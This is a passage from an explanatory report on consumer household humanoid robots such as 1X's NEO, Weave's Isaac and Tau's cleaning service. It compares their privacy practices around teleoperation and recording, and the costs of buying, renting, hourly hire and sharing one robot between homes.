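1X has taken some steps to protect owners' privacy. The owner has to approve each connection by an Expert and can end the session at any time, and lights in the robot's ear rings change color while an Expert is in control, AI News reports. Owners can also set areas that NEO will not enter, and 1X can blur people's faces, according to The Robot Report. Weave's operators see through cameras on the robot's head and wrists but receive no sound, according to Trend Hunter's *Weave Robotics Unveiled the 'Isaac 0' Home Laundry Robot* (2026).

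These controls cover live sessions better than recordings. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes a Reddit user who pointed out that police with a warrant could see the footage 1X stores. Kathleen McGee told TechRadar that, before buying, people should be very clear about how a company uses and shares the data.

Tau collects the most data and openly links this to its price. Its cameras record the whole visit, and KTVU's *Robot house cleaning service is being offered in this Bay Area city* reports that customers can't turn this off. Tau trains its software on the footage without blurring faces, and keeps the footage indefinitely unless the customer asks the company to delete it. Even then, Tau can't remove what a model has already learned. The Gadgeteer's *Tau’s $30 Robot Cleaner Signs Away Your Home Footage* (2026) reports that the terms also give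 Tau a permanent license to the footage. The company has turned off the microphones and promises not to run facial recognition or sell personal information.

Human cleaners also see inside the home, and many have keys, so some customers will care little about an operator. The recording is the bigger difference, because nobody can replay what a cleaner saw. Privacy rules also limit the service. Tau's robots stay out of bedrooms and bathrooms unless the customer asks them in, but bathroom scrubbing is one of the chores people most want robots to do.

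### Buying or renting

Renting NEO at $499 a month costs as much as buying it after 40 months, and renting Isaac 1 at $449 a month reaches its purchase price after 18. Over five years, NEO costs $29,940 to rent and about $22,000 to buy, including two years of running costs after the warranty. Isaac 1 costs $26,940 to rent for five years and about $10,000 to buy and run, assuming it has the same two-year warranty as Isaac 0.

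Renting for five years costs the same as buying the robot with a loan at about 17% annual interest for NEO and about 64% for Isaac 1, so renting an Isaac 1 for that long makes sense for almost no one.

But renters can give the robot back. Renting a NEO for six months costs $2,994, or 15% of its purchase price. Someone who can't resell the robot and sees more than a 15% chance of giving up on it within six months is better off renting first. That probably describes most people, since no private customer has reviewed a NEO. Six months' rent for an Isaac 1 is 34% of its price, so renting first makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance of giving up is higher than that. Renters also lose much less if the maker goes bankrupt, and they aren't left owning an outdated model if a better one soon comes out.

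1X promises priority delivery to people who buy NEO for $20,000, and will ship to subscribers later. It may also set a minimum subscription length when it invites a customer to complete the order.

Renting is riskier for the maker than selling. If a NEO costs $15,000 to build, the rent of $5,988 a year covers that in two and a half years. If the household also books two hours of Expert help a week, 1X keeps only about $2,870 of the rent each year and needs more than five years. If a customer returns the robot after six months, 1X has to clean it, test it and find it another home. 1X therefore has a good reason to deliver to buyers first.

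### Hiring by the hour

Tau began offering cleaning visits to the public in late July 2026. Maxam (2026), in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*, reports that Tau usually sends two robots, each with its own operator, and now also serves Los Angeles. Visits last one to three hours. A weekly visit with two robots now costs $60 and a one-time visit costs $100, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes a test by MIT Technology Review. At the weekly rate, each robot costs $30 an hour.

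The table compares a year of owning or renting with hiring at that rate.

| | Cost per year | Hours of hire per week for the same money |
|---|---|---|
| Buy NEO, five-year life | $5,090 | 3.3 |
| Rent NEO | $5,988 | 3.8 |
| Buy Isaac 1, five-year life | $2,260 | 1.4 |
| Rent Isaac 1 | $5,388 | 3.5 |

A household that wants a humanoid for less than about three hours a week is better off hiring one, as long as Tau's price lasts. But a robot gets much less done in that time than a person would. If each robot works at half a person's speed, which would be fast for current machines, Tau's two robots together do an hour of human work for $60, while a human cleaner charges about $40.

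MIT Technology Review's reporter found the robots thorough but slow. On the first visit, the robot struggled with the building's front stairs, stalled repeatedly and left before the hour was up. Tau blamed the heat, which had shut down the operator's equipment, and didn't charge. The second visit went better, but the robot left taps dripping and knocked things over. Tau has completed only a couple of hundred cleanings, so these may be early problems. Someone still has to pay for the damage, and geekspin reports that Tau's competitor Gatsby promises to replace anything its robot breaks.

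Tau's service also takes more of the customer's time than an ordinary cleaner's, because an adult has to stay home throughout the visit. The customer can read or work during it, though, and doesn't have to supervise the robot.

Tau almost certainly loses money on each $60 visit. Its robots cost $50,000 each to make, according to CBS News. If each cleans for 3,000 hours over its life, that is about $17 an hour, or $33 for two robots. Two operators cost another $60, and having staff bring the robots by minivan might cost $40 in wages and driving. The total is about $133. In return for the $73 loss, Tau gets an hour of recordings from two robots in a real home. It may consider that cheap, but it will have to raise the price if it ever needs the cleaning itself to make money.

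Better software alone would not be enough. If one operator could look after ten robots, the operators' cost for a one-hour visit would fall from $60 to $6, but the robots and the van would still cost $73. Longer visits would then help more, because the van makes the same trip for a three-hour visit, which would cost Tau about $158 and bring in $180. Cornelia Weinzierl, one of Tau's founders, told MIT Technology Review that the robot can already vacuum and mop without human help, so some of these savings may come soon.

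Local rules may add to the costs. KQED reports that a county official in the Bay Area has proposed requiring permits for commercial humanoids, partly to collect data on risks such as fires and job losses.

### Sharing a robot between homes

A robot in one home is idle most of the day. If a $20,000 NEO works two hours a day for five years, its price comes to $5.48 per working hour. If four homes share it and it works eight hours a day, that falls to $1.37, provided it still lasts five years. It may not, because a wrist that moves every five seconds would reach its two million movements in less than a year at eight hours a day. Repairs cost about the same per working hour however many homes use the robot, so sharing reduces only the part of the cost that comes from age, because the robot becomes outdated or its maker goes out of business.

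Transport can easily cost more than sharing saves. A $40 van trip that delivers two robots for two hours adds $10 to each working hour, more than twice the $4.11 saved. Sharing makes much more sense in an apartment building, where the robot could take the elevator from one home to the next. A landlord could own it and include it in the rent. For now, 1X's terms rule this out for NEO because they allow only personal use.

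The Chinese household services platform 58.com solves the transport problem by sending the robot with a human cleaner, who has to travel anyway. It charges 149 yuan ($22) for three hours with the cleaner and a wheeled robot from X Square, according to AFP's *AI robot cleaners leave the lab for China’s living rooms* (2026). The robot tidies while the cleaner does jobs such as the kitchen and windows, and the cleaner can help it if it gets stuck. One cleaner said the robot had "reduced the workload a bit". At that price the robot adds little to the bill, but it also saves little labor, and AFP describes such services as mostly a way to gather data.

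None of these arrangements suits small daily jobs. Four families might share a robot that mops each home's floors on a different day, but they will all want the dinner dishes done at about the same time.
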